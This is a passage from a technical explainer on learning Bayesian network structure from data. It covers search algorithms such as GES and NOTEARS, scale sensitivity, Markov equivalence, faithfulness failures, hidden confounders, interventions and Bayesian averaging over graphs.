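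This applies to the worst case. A particular dataset may still be easy, and a program may find a good graph without being able to prove that it is the best. Some restricted kinds of network are also easy, as the Chow-Liu method shows for trees, but other simple kinds are hard. A polytree is a DAG that would have no loops even if its arrows were plain lines, so it differs from a tree only in letting a variable have several parents. *Exact and Approximate Algorithms for Polytree Learning* (2026) cites a proof that finding the best polytree is NP-hard even with at most two parents per variable. Finding the best single chain of arrows through the variables is also NP-hard, although few networks are easier to read. This task resembles the travelling salesman problem of finding the best order in which to visit a set of cities.

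A user can instead restrict which pairs of variables an arrow may join. Theorists call the graph of permitted edges the superstructure, and the first stage of max-min hill-climbing produces something similar. *The Complexity of Bayesian Network Learning* (Ganian and Korchemna, 2021) identifies which kinds of superstructure make the search manageable. It counts a search as manageable if the time grows only polynomially, with a fixed exponent, in the number of variables n, even if it grows steeply with some measure k of the superstructure's complexity. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n² steps, which meets this standard, needs about a billion, while one that takes nᵏ steps, which does not, needs 10³⁰.

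Many natural restrictions fail this test. The problem remains hard when k is the treewidth, a common measure of how far a graph is from being a tree, or when k is the size of the smallest group of variables that touches every permitted edge. The problem can therefore be hard even when every edge in the superstructure involves one of a few hubs.

Ganian and Korchemna found that counting surplus edges works better. Their algorithm meets the standard when k is the smallest number of edges whose removal would leave no loops. It first shrinks the problem to one whose number of variables is proportional to k, so a tree with ten extra edges reduces to a fairly small problem however many variables it has. A superstructure made of many separate loops has a large k, but they also proved a version of the result that counts only the loops passing near any one variable.

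The search becomes easier still if the score of a set of parents is the sum of its members' scores, because a low treewidth is then enough. Scores such as BIC do not have this property. In the example of two coins and a light that is on if either lands heads, each coin alone removes 0.31 bits of uncertainty about the light, but together they remove 0.81. Some practical programs approximate the score of a set by adding up its members' scores and then correcting the total slightly.

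### Exact search

Dynamic programming finds the best network for small sets of variables and uses the results for larger ones. In any DAG, at least one variable has no arrows leading out of it. If X is such a variable in the best network on a set S, then the rest of the network must be the best one for the remaining variables, since otherwise the program could improve it. This gives a rule:

Best(S) = the highest value, over every X in S, of Best(S without X) + the best score X can get with parents from S without X

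The program starts from the empty set and works up to larger sets. It never creates a loop, because each variable takes its parents from those already in place. For ten variables, it handles 1,024 sets and 5,120 choices of X, instead of 4.2 × 10¹⁸ graphs.

Each extra variable doubles the number of sets, and memory is usually the first limit a program reaches. *An Efficient Procedure for Computing Bayesian Network Structure Learning* (2024) describes a method that saves memory by processing the sets in layers, grouped by size. The method solved a 28-variable problem based on ALARM, the hospital-monitoring network. Twenty-eight variables have 268 million subsets, and 40 million of these contain 14 variables, so the middle layers take up most of the space.

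Integer programming represents a network as a set of on/off switches. Each switch stands for one variable having one particular set of parents, and exactly one switch per variable must be on. To prevent loops, every group of variables must include at least one with no parents inside the group. General-purpose software then searches for the network with the highest total score. It can also calculate an upper limit on the score, so a user who stops it early knows how much better the best network could be.

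Written out in full, the problem has n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ switches and about 2ⁿ constraints. According to *Inexact Column Generation for Bayesian Network Structure Learning via Difference-of-Submodular Optimization* (2025), programs begin with a few constraints, add others only when a proposed solution violates them, and usually limit the number of parents each variable can have. For 30 variables, a limit of three parents cuts the number of switches from 16 billion to 122,700. The program in *ExDAG* (2024) also avoids listing all the constraints at the start. With a limit on parents, integer programming can handle dozens of variables, and sometimes more if few sets of parents have competitive scores. Readers of the result should know about the limit, because it may be the reason that no variable in the network has more than three parents.

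So far, exact search has handled fewer variables when graphs allow for hidden common causes and feedback loops. *Exact Graph Learning via Integer Programming* (2026) reports that one 2025 formulation for such graphs guarantees the best answer but becomes too large beyond six variables.

### Searching over orderings

The problem is much simpler if the program already has an order in which parents always come before their children. It can then select the best parents for each variable from those earlier in the order, independently of its other selections, and no loop can arise. The difficulty is finding a good order.

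Marc Teyssier and Daphne Koller's ordering-based search (2005) starts with an order of the variables and swaps neighbours as long as the score improves. A swap changes the available parents of only two variables, so the program can evaluate it quickly. The search can stop at an order that no single swap improves, even though a better one exists. Ganian and Korchemna mention later programs by Mauro Scanagatta and colleagues that handle thousands of variables, using approximate scores and a limit on the number of parents.

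For still larger problems, some programs divide the variables into groups, learn a network for each and join the results. *Scalable Structure Learning of Bayesian Networks by Learning Algorithm Ensembles* (2025) reports that using several learning algorithms together instead of one usually made this approach 30% to 225% more accurate on datasets with 10,000 variables, and that the method also worked on 30,000. The gains are relative to other approximate methods, and nobody can calculate the best possible score for datasets this large.

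### Greedy hill-climbing

Greedy hill-climbing, the second stage of max-min hill-climbing, changes the graph directly. It usually starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the single change that raises the score most, until no change raises it. It is fast and easy to follow, and a user can list the points gained at each step. But it can stop at a graph that doesn't have the best possible score, even in very small problems.

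Suppose a program uses BIC to score structures on 1,000 records of the two coins, X and Y, and the light, Z, with each combination of heads and tails in 250 records. The best first move is to add an arrow between one coin and the light, which gains 212 points in either direction. If the program happens to choose Z → X, it then adds Y → Z for another 212 points. The resulting chain, Y → Z → X, implies that the coins are independent once the state of the light is known. This is false, so the program gains a further 124 points by adding Y → X.

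The search now stops at a graph with three arrows, because no single change raises its score. The true graph, X → Z ← Y, has only two arrows, so it needs one fewer free number and scores 3.5 points higher. Programs can reduce the risk of stopping at a worse graph by restarting from random graphs, or by accepting moves that don't raise the score while avoiding recently visited graphs. Neither method guarantees the best graph.

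### Greedy equivalence search

Greedy equivalence search (GES) delays decisions about the direction of arrows by moving between Markov equivalence classes instead of single DAGs. Each class contains all the DAGs that imply the same conditional independences. For example, X → Z and Z → X belong to the same class if there are no other variables. Christopher Meek proposed GES in the 1990s, and Chickering published its best-known form in 2002.

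In the coin example, GES also begins by joining X and Z, but it leaves the direction of the arrow undecided. It then considers adding Y → Z to each version. The addition gains 212 points if the first arrow is Z → X and 340 if it is X → Z, so GES chooses the second and finds the true graph.

Nazaret and Blei (2025), in *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search*, describe the full procedure:

1. Start with no edges. Consider every insertion, which means taking any DAG in the current class, adding an arrow and finding the class of the result. Apply the insertion that raises the score most, and repeat until none does.
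2. Consider every deletion in the same way, and repeat until none raises the score.
3. Optionally, do the same with reversals, which often helps when data are limited.

With enough data, the graph produced by the first phase can represent every dependence in the records but may contain unnecessary edges, which the second phase removes. Chickering proved that GES reaches the true equivalence class as the number of records grows without limit. The proof requires a score that rises when an added edge captures a new dependence and falls when it does not, as BIC does for standard models. It also requires that no unmeasured variable influence two measured ones, and that the data be faithful to the graph, meaning that no independence results from probabilities that happen to cancel.

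The last condition fails if we change the coin example so that the light is on when the coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the light, so no single arrow raises the score, and GES returns an empty graph however many records it has. With 1,000 records, adding arrows from both coins to the light at once would raise the score by more than 680 points.

The guarantee does not contradict the hardness results, because it does not limit how long the search takes. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025) notes that a single step may require GES to consider exponentially many neighbouring classes. It also notes that max-min hill-climbing has no comparable guarantee.

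GES often fails with realistic amounts of data. Nazaret and Blei tested it on simulated linear data with up to 100 variables. The graphs it returned had too many edges and lower BIC scores than the true graphs, so the errors came from the search rather than the score. In networks of 50 variables averaging three parents each, GES became less accurate as the sample grew beyond 10,000 records. In a smaller network of 15 variables, it improved again only after 100,000 records.

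Their own version, XGES, makes any deletion that raises the score before it considers insertions. When it finds no more improvements, it deletes one edge at a time anyway, resumes the search from there, and keeps the result if the score ends up higher. XGES keeps the large-sample guarantee, was more accurate than GES on denser graphs, and ran up to ten times faster.

Ejaz and Bareinboim proved that, in the large-sample limit, GES does not need to choose the best insertion, since any that raises the score will do. In a four-variable example with 1,000 records, the highest-scoring insertion led away from the true graph in 31 of 100 simulated datasets. Their program therefore skips a pair of variables if one way of joining them lowers the score, which suggests that they are not directly connected. It was up to ten times as fast as GES, and one version made as few as half as many errors. In networks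 with 150 variables and about 300 arrows, that version got about 30 edges wrong from 10,000 records. Almost all of these errors were extra edges or wrong directions rather than missing edges. Users can also name arrows they expect, which the program tries first but adds only if they raise the score.

Ejaz and Bareinboim ran tests with up to 500 variables. In 2017, Joseph Ramsey and colleagues reported that a parallel version of GES could learn sparse networks with a million variables. Nazaret and Blei found that the parallel version misses some valid insertions and is slightly less accurate than the original.

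### NOTEARS

All the methods so far choose between separate graphs. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a problem of adjusting continuous numbers, which made it possible to use the kind of optimisation that trains neural networks. Their method, NOTEARS, represents a network of d variables as a table of weights, W, with d rows and d columns. The entry in row i and column j says how much variable j changes when variable i rises by one unit, and a zero means that there is no arrow. The program looks for weights that predict each variable well from its parents:

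F(W) = (1 / 2n) × sum of squared prediction errors + λ × sum of the absolute values of the weights

Here n is the number of records, and λ sets the strength of the penalty that pushes small weights towards zero. Without another condition, the program would let variables predict each other in loops. Zheng and colleagues excluded loops with one equation:

h(W) = tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, so W ∘ W contains the squares of the weights. Squares are never negative, so loops with opposite signs can't cancel. If M is this table of squares, then exp(M) = I + M + M²/2 + M³/6 + …, where I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal of M² adds up the routes that leave a variable and return to it in two steps, the diagonal of M³ does the same for three steps, and so on. The trace, tr, sums the diagonal. I contributes d to this sum, and anything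 above d must come from a loop, so h(W) is zero exactly when the graph is a DAG.

With two variables and weights a and b in the two directions, h(W) equals 2 cosh(ab) − 2. If both weights are 1, this is 1.09. If b shrinks to 0.1 it is 0.01, and at b = 0 it vanishes. Because h changes smoothly, a program can calculate how each weight affects it and adjust them all together:

1. Set every weight to zero.
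2. Follow the gradient to minimise F(W) + α h(W) + (μ/2) h(W)², where α and μ control how heavily loops count.
3. Raise α by μ × h(W), increase μ, and minimise again from the current weights.
4. Stop when h(W) is tiny, for example below 10⁻⁸.
5. Set every weight below a threshold, often 0.3, to zero and read the rest as arrows.

*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) notes that the fourth step does not ensure a DAG, because faint loops may remain. The fifth step is meant to remove them. With the equation, the program no longer has to list graphs, but the underlying problem is still not easy, because the program can settle on weights that are far from the best even though no small adjustment improves them.

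### The variance problem

In their own tests, Zheng and colleagues found NOTEARS more accurate than earlier methods. This was surprising because the simulated data included linear relationships with bell-shaped noise, and such data generally can't determine the arrows' directions beyond the equivalence class. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) offered an explanation. In typical simulations, each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus its own noise, so variance tends to increase along the arrows, and a method that uses squared errors can use this pattern to infer their directions.

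Suppose A affects B with weight 1.5, and both have noise with variance 1. The variance of A is then 1 and that of B is 1.5² + 1 = 3.25. If the arrow runs from A to B, the squared errors are the variance of A plus the variance in B that A leaves unexplained, or 1 + 1 = 2. If it runs from B to A, the total is 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56. NOTEARS favours the smaller total, so it would choose the correct direction. But if A is recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres, its variance becomes 100 and the two totals become 101 and 34. NOTEARS would then reverse the arrow, although only the unit has changed. If both variables are standardised, meaning rescaled to variance 1, the totals are equal and the errors can't be used to determine the direction.

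Reisach and colleagues introduced "varsortability", the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. It averaged more than 0.94 in simulations like those used to test NOTEARS. They wrote a deliberately simple program that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each one from those before it. On the raw data, it matched NOTEARS and a related method called GOLEM. After standardisation, the simple program did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS became much less accurate. In a well-known set of protein measurements, varsortability was only 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

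Standardised data still contain clues to the direction of the arrows. If B affects C in the same way as A affects B, the correlation is 0.83 between A and B but 0.94 between B and C, because noise makes up a smaller share of the variance further along the chain. Reisach and colleagues showed that pointing arrows towards the stronger correlations beats chance even after standardising. A simulated test can therefore still be too easy after its designers have taken this step.

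In *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022) used the weakness to choose NOTEARS's output in advance. They simulated small networks, multiplied some columns by constants and ran NOTEARS again. When they could rescale every column, they always managed to reverse chains or turn chains, forks and colliders into one another, though sometimes with an extra edge. For example, giving the middle variable of a three-variable chain the largest variance made it a collider. Some of these changes worked even when they could rescale only one column. Rescaling leaves every correlation unchanged, so the usual independence tests would give the same results. An auditor of a NOTEARS graph would need to know the units of the data and why someone chose them.

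### Was variance the whole explanation?

In *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023) agreed that standardising harms these methods but disputed the reason. They constructed a three-variable network in which variance always increases along the arrows (perfect varsortability), yet a wrong graph has smaller squared errors than the true one. In 100 simulations with a million records each, NOTEARS, a version of GOLEM and an exhaustive search all returned the wrong graph. They also proved that such cases do not require finely tuned weights, and that squared errors can favour the true graph even when varsortability is low.

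In their explanation, choosing the graph with the smallest squared errors works, given enough data, if the noise has nearly the same variance in every variable. Standardising divides each variable's noise by a different amount, so the variances are no longer nearly equal. In simulated networks with 50 variables and a degree of four, the largest noise variance after standardisation was on average about 2,000 times the smallest. Any method based on squared errors should then struggle, whether it adjusts weights or searches graph by graph. The two explanations lead to similar advice for real data, because the noise variances are usually unknown and the units are often arbitrary.

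A natural remedy is a score that allows each variable its own noise level. One version of GOLEM uses such a score, and in theory its best solution does not depend on the units. Ng and colleagues tested it with 50 variables, about 50 arrows and a million records. It made 120 errors on average, while PC made 1.6 and the fast version of GES made 0.6. A graph with no arrows would have had about 50 errors. But GOLEM did well when it started from the graph that fast GES had found, which suggests that the errors came from its search getting stuck rather than from its score.

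Ng and colleagues also questioned the threshold of 0.3. The true weights in the usual simulations are never between −0.5 and 0.5, so this threshold removes false arrows with little risk to true ones. When they simulated weaker effects with a large sample, the threshold removed many true arrows. No one knows the range of the true weights in a real dataset, and the arrows a reader sees depend partly on the threshold.

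### Continuous methods in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since changed almost every part of NOTEARS. *Structurally Separated DAG Learning with Multi-Scale Normalized Closure* (Feng and Yan, 2026) describes several successors. DAGMA replaces the exponential with a determinant that detects long loops better. COSMO gives each variable a priority and points arrows according to it, which avoids the slow loop calculation. SDCD uses a more stable condition and learns in two stages. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) extends the approach to yes-or-no variables, the kind found in most hand-built networks. In its general form, the table of parameters has 2ᵖ rows for p variables, which is more than a million rows for 20 variables.

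Search is still the weak point. *Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning* (2026) attributes this partly to the gradient of the loop condition, which is zero at every DAG. In the two-variable example, h hardly changes when b moves slightly away from zero, so the condition gives the program little guidance near a valid graph. The paper proposes allowing only positive weights, which makes the squaring unnecessary but excludes relationships in which one variable lowers another. *Nonnegative DAG Learning via Concomitant Estimation* (2026) also uses positive weights and addresses the bias that arises when noise levels differ.

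*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) provides theoretical guarantees for limited samples and some nonlinear relationships. The guarantees apply to the best solution of the optimisation problem, which a program that follows gradients may not find.

In the comparison by Ejaz and Bareinboim, NOTEARS averaged about 125 errors on networks with 100 variables and about 200 arrows, far more than GES or PC, although its running time appeared to grow more slowly. Continuous methods remain attractive for nonlinear relationships because they can use neural networks to predict each variable from its parents. However, they lack the large-sample guarantee of GES and do not provide a list of tests to explain each missing edge, as PC does.

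Benchmarks have changed less than the methods. Feng and Yan's program, published in November 2026, was more accurate than DAGMA on dense simulated graphs and about equal on sparse ones. Feng and Yan ran DAGMA with a reduced computing budget. They also did not standardise the simulated data, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if the units changed.

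## What can data alone not settle about the structure?

In the example of 100 records of A and B, an arrow from A to B scored exactly as well as an arrow from B to A, and more records would not have broken the tie. A program cannot answer some questions about a network's structure however much data it has, and it can answer others only by making assumptions that it cannot confirm from the records.

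### Graphs that fit equally well

The chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply the same thing, which is that X and Z are independent for anyone who knows Y. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed with Bayes' rule that the tables of any one of these graphs can be converted into tables for the others:

P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y)

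The fictitious loan network, group → area → decision, fits the records equally well with its arrows reversed. If the two groups are the same size, the bank approves 54% of all applications. About 22% of approved applicants come from poor areas, and 75% of applicants from poor areas belong to group A. The original network gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09 that an applicant belongs to group A, comes from a poor area and gets the loan. The reversed network gives 0.54 × 0.222 × 0.75, which is also 0.09, and the other seven combinations match too. People reject the reversed network because they know, from outside the records, that a bank's decision can't change an applicant's group.

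In the collider X → Y ← Z, by contrast, X and Z are independent but generally become dependent when someone learns Y, as the two coins did when the light was on. No choice of tables for a chain or a fork can reproduce this pattern.

Verma and Pearl turned the difference into a general rule. Two DAGs imply the same conditional independences exactly when they have:

- the same edges, ignoring direction
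- the same unshielded colliders, meaning places where two arrows meet and no edge joins the variables they come from

All the DAGs that match in both respects form a Markov equivalence class. PC and GES usually return a partly directed graph that represents the whole class. An arrow means that every DAG in the class has that arrow, and a plain line means that its direction varies among them. A reader can't choose each line's direction independently. In the pavement network, pointing both lines at season would create a new collider, so only three of the four combinations fit the tests.

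This uncertainty carries over to any estimate of an effect. *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (Colombo, Maathuis and colleagues, 2012) describes a method called IDA, which calculates the effect under each DAG in the class and uses the results as bounds. In the loan example, moving an applicant out of a poor area raises the chance of approval by 40 percentage points if the arrow runs from area to decision and has no effect if it runs the other way, and the records alone can't show which is right.

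Sparse networks are the easiest to read, but data often leave the direction of their arrows undecided. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) proves that the equivalence classes of sparse random DAGs are typically enormous. If A has no parents and B's only parent is A, reversing the arrow between them changes no independence, so a graph with 20 separate pairs like this has at least 2²⁰, or about a million, equivalents. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (reposted in 2013) reports that classes of ten-variable DAGs contain only 3.7 graphs on average, and that about 27% of classes contain just one. But these figures count every possible DAG equally, and most possible DAGs are dense.

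### Independences that arise by coincidence

Every independence that a DAG implies must hold in the data it generates, apart from sampling error. Most learning methods also assume the converse, that every independence in the data follows from the graph. This assumption is called faithfulness. The standard counterexample is the exclusive-or, a variant of the matching coins example on which GES failed. In this version, the light, Z, is on only when the two fair coins, X and Y, differ.

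| X | Y | Z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | off | 1/4 |
| heads | tails | on | 1/4 |
| tails | heads | on | 1/4 |
| tails | tails | off | 1/4 |

Neither coin alone gives any information about the light, although together they determine it. Every pair of variables is therefore independent, so PC deletes all three edges in its first round. It returns an empty graph, which gives each of the eight combinations of values a probability of 1/8, even though four never occur.

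A program that scored every graph would detect the dependence but couldn't identify which variable was the light. Any two of the variables determine the third, so X → Z ← Y, X → Y ← Z and Y → X ← Z all fit equally well, even though they belong to different equivalence classes. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) points out that noise does not solve the problem. If the light is wrong one time in ten, every pair is still independent.

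*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) acknowledges that relationships like this may not be common in nature. Faithfulness can also fail in a more ordinary way, when effects cancel out. Exercise might reduce a person's weight directly but also increase it by increasing appetite. If exercise affects appetite with strength 0.5, appetite affects weight with strength 0.6, and the direct effect of exercise on weight is −0.3, the total effect is −0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, so exercise and weight would look unrelated.

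The usual defence of assuming faithfulness is that exact cancellation requires a perfect coincidence. In *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, a 1995 paper reposted in 2013, Spirtes, Meek and Richardson cite proofs that in standard models the combinations of strengths that violate faithfulness have a total volume of zero. But near-cancellation can cause the same errors. If coin Y lands heads 51% of the time, X and the light have a correlation of only 0.02 in size. A test at the 5% level would need about 9,600 records to have an even chance of detecting it.

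Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, measured how often such near misses occur. For each setting, they simulated linear networks on 10,000 random graphs, with effect strengths drawn evenly from −1 to 1, and counted the networks in which at least one dependence implied by the graph had a correlation below a chosen threshold. The table gives their results for ten variables with about two neighbours each. The last column, calculated from Fisher's z test, shows how many records give an even chance of detecting a correlation exactly at the threshold.

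| Threshold | Networks with a near-violation | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly all | about 400 |
| 0.01 | about 90% | about 38,000 |
| 0.001 | about 70% | about 3.8 million |

This standard is strict because a single near-zero value is enough to count. Ten variables form 45 pairs, each with 256 possible sets of other variables to hold fixed, which gives up to 11,520 values. PC does not run all these tests, but the proportions fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted only dependences between neighbours, with limited sets held fixed.

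Excluding weak effects helped in sparse graphs, especially trees, where only one path connects any two variables, so effects can't cancel. It made little difference in dense graphs, because strong effects can cancel too. In their 2026 simulations of 1,000 ten-variable networks, Jahn and colleagues found that apparent violations were still very common, although one version of their weaker assumption rarely failed.

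### Hidden common causes

So far, the records have included every variable that matters. Suppose instead that a clinic records whether patients have yellow fingers, a cough or a fever. Smoking causes yellow fingers and coughing, and a virus causes coughing and fever, but the clinic records neither smoking nor infection. Smoking and infection are unrelated, so yellow fingers and fever are independent. They become dependent among patients who cough, because a cougher without a fever is more likely to be a smoker. PC would therefore return:

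yellow fingers → cough ← fever

Both arrows are false as causal claims, since cleaning a patient's fingers would not cure the cough. Colombo and colleagues use a graph of this shape to show why PC is unreliable when variables are missing. Every test gave the right answer, and with data from more patients PC would only produce the same wrong arrows more consistently.

Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which allows for such latent variables, deletes edges much as PC does, runs some further tests and then puts a mark at each end of every remaining edge. According to *Relational Causal Discovery with Latent Confounders* (2025), it draws an arrowhead or a plain tail only if all the graphs that fit the tests agree on that mark. Otherwise it draws a circle. If nothing has distorted the selection of records, the edges have these meanings:

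| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A → B | A causes B, perhaps through other variables |
| A ↔ B | A hidden common cause affects both, and neither causes the other |
| A o→ B | B does not cause A, but A may or may not cause B |
| A o–o B | Neither end is settled |

For the clinic, FCI returns yellow fingers o→ cough ←o fever. The arrowheads correctly mean that coughing causes neither of the others, and the circles leave open whether they cause coughing. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (2020) uses graphs of this kind to explain the outputs of black boxes, so an auditor may also see these marks outside ordinary structure learning. It is easy to misread A → B as ruling out a hidden common cause of A and B. It does not, because the graph has room for only one edge between two variables, as *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023)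 notes.

FCI can sometimes identify a cause even when there may be hidden variables. In the pavement network, rain and the sprinkler both point into wet, and rain is independent of slipperiness given wetness. If a hidden variable, rather than wetness itself, explained why wet pavements are slippery, wetness would be a collider between rain and that variable. Rain and slipperiness would then be dependent given wetness. Their independence rules this out, so FCI can identify wetness as a cause of slipperiness. This reasoning doesn't work with only two dependent variables, and Spirtes and colleagues observe that infinitely many graphs with hidden variables would fit.

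Even the edges become less certain when hidden common causes are possible. Equivalent DAGs always have the same edges, but Jahn and colleagues proved that a random graph that allows for such causes has on average exponentially many equivalents with different edges. FCI also depends on faithfulness, and according to *Efficient Latent Variable Causal Discovery* (2025), one coincidental independence can lead to a graph that matches no possible set of causes.

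The way records enter the dataset can also create false connections. If a council records the weather only on days when someone slips, rain and the sprinkler will be dependent in its data, even within a single season. Spirtes and colleagues point out that larger samples reduce random error but not this selection bias.

### Experiments, noise and time

An intervention, which sets a variable from outside, gives the most direct evidence about an arrow's direction. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-Treatment Selection* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the patterns to look for. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes X.

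| True structure | How common each value of Y is | How Y depends on the value of X |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | changes | stays the same |
| Y → X | stays the same | changes |
| Hidden common cause | stays the same | changes |

If the clinic dyed some patients' fingers yellow, the number of people coughing would not change, but coughing would become less common among those with yellow fingers. That result would rule out X → Y. The other two rows are identical, so the clinic would need a second experiment, such as suppressing coughs, to tell them apart.

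Researchers may not need many experiments. Jahn and colleagues note that a single intervention on the middle variable resolves an ambiguous trio. They estimate that intervening on two of the 11 variables in their light tunnel would settle most of the open directions. Sethuraman and Fekri (2025), in *Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders*, cite a proof that experimenting on each variable separately is enough to identify the whole graph in linear systems, even with feedback loops and hidden common causes. For nonlinear systems with both complications, nobody yet knows which experiments are enough. Interventions also reduce the problem of cancellation. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) proves, for linear models with equal noise, that its assumption fails only if some individual arrow is weak, whereas tests on observational data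 can also fail when strong arrows cancel.

But experiments depend on assumptions too. The experimenter has to know which variables the intervention changed directly. Luo and colleagues add that discarding records afterwards can imitate a causal effect, for example when a clinical trial analyses only the participants who attended at least 80% of their visits. And experimenters can't control many variables, such as an applicant's race. Sometimes a natural experiment can help, as when the American draft lottery separated military service from its usual causes, such as social background (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*).

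Even without an intervention, the shape of the noise may reveal which variable affects the other. In 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced LiNGAM ("linear non-Gaussian acyclic model"), which uses this idea. Suppose X is the first of two dice and Y is their total, so the second die is the noise added to X. Predicting Y from X leaves an error with the same six possible values whatever X is. The best straight-line prediction of X from Y is Y/2, which is exactly right when the total is 12 but can be off by as much as 2.5 when it is 7. The error is independent of the predictor only when predicting Y from X, so X must affect Y.

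With enough data, LiNGAM can identify the full DAG and does not need faithfulness. It assumes linear relationships, independent noise that is not bell-shaped, and no hidden common causes. If all the noise were bell-shaped, predicting either of two linked variables from the other would leave errors independent of the predictor, so the errors would not show which way the arrow points.

Patrik Hoyer and colleagues extended the idea to curved relationships in 2008. In their additive noise model, Y equals a function of X plus noise that is independent of X. If the function is curved, a model of the same form rarely fits in the reverse direction, even if the noise is bell-shaped. Suppose Y is X² plus a little noise. When Y is 4, X is near either 2 or −2, but when Y is 0, X is near 0, so the error in predicting X from Y depends on Y. The method can fail if the noise grows with X, as it often does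 for incomes or prices. Both methods were designed for numerical measurements and are little help with yes-or-no variables like those in the loan network.

Time order is simpler, because a later event can't cause an earlier one. Uhler and colleagues explain that if a program knows the order of the variables, it only has to check, for each variable, which earlier ones still matter when all the other earlier ones are held fixed. Coincidental cancellations are then no longer a problem, and the program can even learn the exclusive-or. But time order does not reveal hidden common causes. A barometer falls before a storm because low air pressure affects both. *seq2cause* (2026), which learns from sequences of events, therefore assumes that causes come before their effects and that the data include every relevant variable. Verma and Pearl suggest that if every graph that fits the data has an arrow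 from a later event to an earlier one, a hidden common cause may be responsible.

### Probabilities instead of one graph

Even when the assumptions hold, a small sample may support several graphs almost equally. In the weaker example of A and B, where the variables matched in 60 of 100 records, the graph with no arrow scored 0.3 points better on BIC than either graph with an arrow. If all three graphs were equally plausible beforehand, each graph with an arrow is about 0.75 times as probable as the empty one. This gives the empty graph a probability of 40% and each of the others 30%, so the probability that A and B are connected is 60%, even though the best-scoring graph has no arrow.

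These three percentages are the posterior over graphs:

P(graph | records) ∝ P(records | graph) × P(graph)

The last factor, the graph's probability before seeing the data, matters in small samples. If a user had started with even odds between an edge and no edge, the probability of an edge would be 43% instead of 60%. The probability of an arrow is the total probability of the graphs that contain it. Han, Vo and Brown (2025) note in *Large-Scale Bayesian Causal Discovery with Interventional Data* that an exact calculation is feasible only for the smallest problems, so programs estimate these probabilities from a sample of graphs.

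Order sampling, which Nir Friedman and Daphne Koller published in 2003, samples orderings of the variables. For a fixed order, a program can add up the probabilities of all the compatible graphs without listing them:

P(records | order) = product over all variables of the sum, over permitted sets of earlier parents, of the score for that set

The scores here are probabilities rather than logarithms, and they include the prior for each set of parents. With ten variables and at most three parents each, the last variable in the order has only 130 possible sets of parents. The program repeatedly proposes a small change to the order. It always accepts the change if the new order is more probable, and accepts it one time in ten if the new order is a tenth as probable. After many steps, it has visited the orders roughly in proportion to their probability and can average over them to estimate how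 probable each arrow is.

Treating all orders as equally plausible biases the results towards graphs that fit many of them. The fork X ← Y → Z fits two orders, while the chains X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z fit one each, so the fork comes out twice as probable as either chain, although no observations could tell them apart. The sampler can also get stuck among similar orders, so users should check that runs from different starting points agree.

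Bootstrap averaging is easier to add to an existing program. Friedman and colleagues proposed it for Bayesian networks in 1999. The program draws a new dataset of the same size from the original records, allowing repeats, and learns a graph from it. After perhaps 200 repetitions, it reports how often each arrow appeared. This measures how stable the result is, not how likely it is to be right. With enough patients, the false arrow from yellow fingers to cough would appear in almost every repetition.

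Generative flow networks build graphs with a neural network. Tristan Deleu and colleagues applied them to Bayesian networks in 2022. Their program starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, without ever creating a loop, until it stops. Training adjusts the neural network so that the chance of stopping at a graph is proportional to that graph's posterior probability. After training, the program can generate new graphs quickly. The neural network is a black box and may miss some good graphs, but a user can check any two of its graphs by comparing their scores.

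A user who receives thousands of graphs can't read them all. The usual summary is a table with a probability for each arrow, but this is also long for a large network. Han and colleagues applied their method to 521 genes, which have 270,920 possible arrows. The probabilities can also be ambiguous. A 50% probability for A → B may mean that A and B are certainly connected but the direction is unknown, or that B → A is impossible and the connection itself is in doubt. More records would help only in the second case. A clearer table would give three probabilities for each pair, one for each direction and one for no connection.

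Combining the most probable arrows into one graph is also risky. Suppose a posterior consists of three equally probable chains: A → B → C, B → C → A and C → A → B. Each of the arrows A → B, B → C and C → A appears in two of the three chains, so each has a probability of 67%. Drawing all three arrows would produce a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain.

Users can avoid this by using a program to query whole graphs. For the loan data, it could calculate the share of sampled graphs in which any path of arrows leads from group to decision. This share takes the uncertainty into account, and users can look at examples of graphs with and without such a path. The model now reflects more accurately what the data support, but it has lost much of what Lipton called simulatability because there is no longer one set of tables from which to calculate a prediction by hand.

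### Prediction or cause?

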